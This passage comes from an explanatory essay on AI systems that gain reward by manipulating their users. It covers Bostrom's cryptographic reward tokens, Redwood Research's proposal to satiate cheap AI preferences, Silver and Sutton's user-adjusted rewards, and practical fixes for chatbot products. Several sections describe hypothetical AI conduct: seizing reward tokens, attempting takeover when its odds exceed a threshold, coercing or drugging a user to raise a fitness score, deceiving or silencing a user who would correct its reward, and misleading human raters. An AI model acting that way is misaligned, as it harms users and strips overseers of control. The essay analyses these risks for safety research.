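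The simulated users' interests still changed under every method, because these users become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations shift their tastes somewhat, and accurate ones shift them more. Removing a system's incentive to change people makes it safe only if those people are *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them seldom harm them. The researchers suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand many competing influences. A lonely person's attachment to a companion that is always available seems less stable.

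The method also needs an estimate of how the person would have developed by default. Experiments generally can't supply this over several steps, so the designer has to rely on a simulation or an assumption. Choosing what to mark as delicate is difficult too. If a pupil's knowledge is marked as delicate, a tutor gets no reward for changing it and so has no reason to teach. Removing the reason to influence people also doesn't give the agent a reason to help them. If the person has already fallen into the river, the ice-cream agent takes the short path past him. A feed trained in this way would have no reason to make someone dependent, but it could still exploit a dependence that already existed.

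### Making cooperation pay better

Other proposals leave the agent able to gain from interference but try to make honest work more rewarding. In *Superintelligence*, quoted by Byrnes in *Reward button alignment*, Bostrom imagines an AI that values only secret numbers called cryptographic reward tokens. Its operators generate the tokens before they build it, hand them out steadily while it cooperates, and destroy them if it tries to seize them. The AI can't create tokens by altering its own memory, so wireheading would not help it.

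The first token provides 99 per cent of all the value the AI could ever get, the second provides 99 per cent of what is left, and so on. Bostrom argues that the AI will always cooperate if defecting carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token and cooperating carries less than a 1 per cent risk. If the maximum value is 1, the next token is worth 0.99 and all later ones together are worth 0.01. Even if defecting secured every later token, it would yield at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 0.98. Cooperating yields about 0.99 if the risk is 1 per cent for each token. The steep discount effectively gives the AI a short horizon.

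Bostrom doubted that the risk of cooperating would stay so low. The operators might change their minds, demand more, fail to notice good work or become incapacitated. If the AI puts the chance of any of these happening at 5 per cent and thinks it could seize the tokens with a 2 per cent risk of losing them, it does better by seizing them. The scheme also assumes that people can tell whether the AI has served their interests.

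Byrnes thinks the passage is dated because it assumes that engineers can directly give an AI a final goal. Training shapes an AI's goals less directly, so nobody can give it a precise desire for tokens that weakens by 99 per cent with each one it receives. He thinks the basic idea still holds, since an AI could learn to want tokens in the same way that it learns to want a button pressed. But he thinks even dividing control of the tokens among several people would be only slightly better than using a button on a wall.

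Redwood Research's 2026 proposal, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, is to satisfy whatever easily met wants an AI turns out to have. If a model wants a high score and doesn't care what happens afterwards, the developer can give it one at the end of every task unless it has caught the model undermining human control. The developer looks for a reward that the model values about as much as a 99 per cent chance of getting the easily provided thing it wants most. A model with only easily met wants should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developer will deliver the reward. If it is 90 per cent confident, the threshold is about 89 per cent.

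Redwood Research would satisfy the model's wish for reward separately from the training that shapes the product, so that this training can still teach the model something. For example, the developer could apply a reward of 1 to a copy of the model that it never deploys, and add a small bonus for good work. A satisfied model might still become lazy, but developers can test for that. A more serious worry is that satisfying the model's easily satisfied wants could leave its ambitious ones guiding its behaviour.

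Finding out what a model wants is also difficult. When the proposal's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a certain $50 donation to charity and a chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most, the model mostly denied having such preferences. It reluctantly chose in one conversation and refused in the other. Two conversations reveal very little about the model, but they illustrate the difficulty. The scheme also suits some wants better than others. A number is easy to provide, but a companion AI that wanted hours of real people's attention could be satisfied only by making users worse off.

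### Letting users adjust the reward

Reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) take nearly the opposite approach to MONA in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents to learn from measured results over months or years. They argue that if people judge an agent's actions before seeing the consequences, it can't discover strategies better than those people can recognise. If a user asks for help getting fitter, a neural network could combine his heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The system would use his reported satisfaction to adjust the network, correcting the reward when it goes wrong. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton suggest that such continuous interaction could make agents safer.

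Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that a sufficiently capable agent could raise the fitness reward by forcing the user to do endless cardio on pain of death, attaching his step counter to a paint shaker, or drugging him to make him sleep longer. The user could report being dissatisfied, which would change the reward. Byrnes accepts that developers can fix today's agents by watching for bad behaviour and adjusting the reward, but he expects a capable enough agent to treat such an adjustment as an obstacle, and to deceive the user or stop him from making it.

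Whether the agent would silence the user depends partly on how it plans. An agent that foresees that his feedback will change its reward, and wants to protect its present reward, has a reason to silence him, just as the grid-world agent has a reason to avoid him. The variant that ignores future changes to its reward has no such reason, though it could still force him to exercise. Silver and Sutton's sketch does not specify which design to use. It also makes user feedback the top-level goal, so it would not prevent the problem of the man who is content to spend six hours a day with his chatbot, because his satisfaction would train the network to reward more of the same.

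### What product makers can change now

A company can weaken a chatbot's incentive to influence its users without a new learning algorithm, by taking ratings from people who never talk to the chatbot. Changing a user's standards then no longer affects the score. These raters cost money, may have to read private conversations, and know less than the user about what he needed. The chatbot can still mislead them, as language models misled human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The question the raters answer also matters. Meta, for example, asked its paid annotators which reply was more engaging. The raters also need to supply the reward, not just veto the worst cases as the filters did in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

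Delaying the rating helps against gaming. A user might give a thumbs-up for a booking that failed, but he will know it failed once he gets to the airport. According to Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed a quicker version as a remedy for sycophancy, in which raters see a simulation of an answer's consequences before they judge the answer. But a delay also gives the system time to change the rater. The man with the chatbot, for example, would still approve when he looked back after a year. Farquhar and his co-authors warn that feedback based on outcomes can reward tricks that take several steps, as it did in their loan experiment. It would be safer to show the delayed results to someone else, or to compare them with what the user said he wanted at the start.

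Asking people what they want on reflection, instead of optimising for engagement, can reduce one problem but introduce another. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked a feed this way, the posts were less angry but politically more one-sided.

The simplest change is to leave retention and other signs of engagement out of the reward. This can make a product less popular. In Meta's live test, the chat model trained without hearts in its reward received the fewest hearts from users. A company that leaves engagement out of the reward can still lose the benefit if it chooses which version to launch by how long test users stayed.
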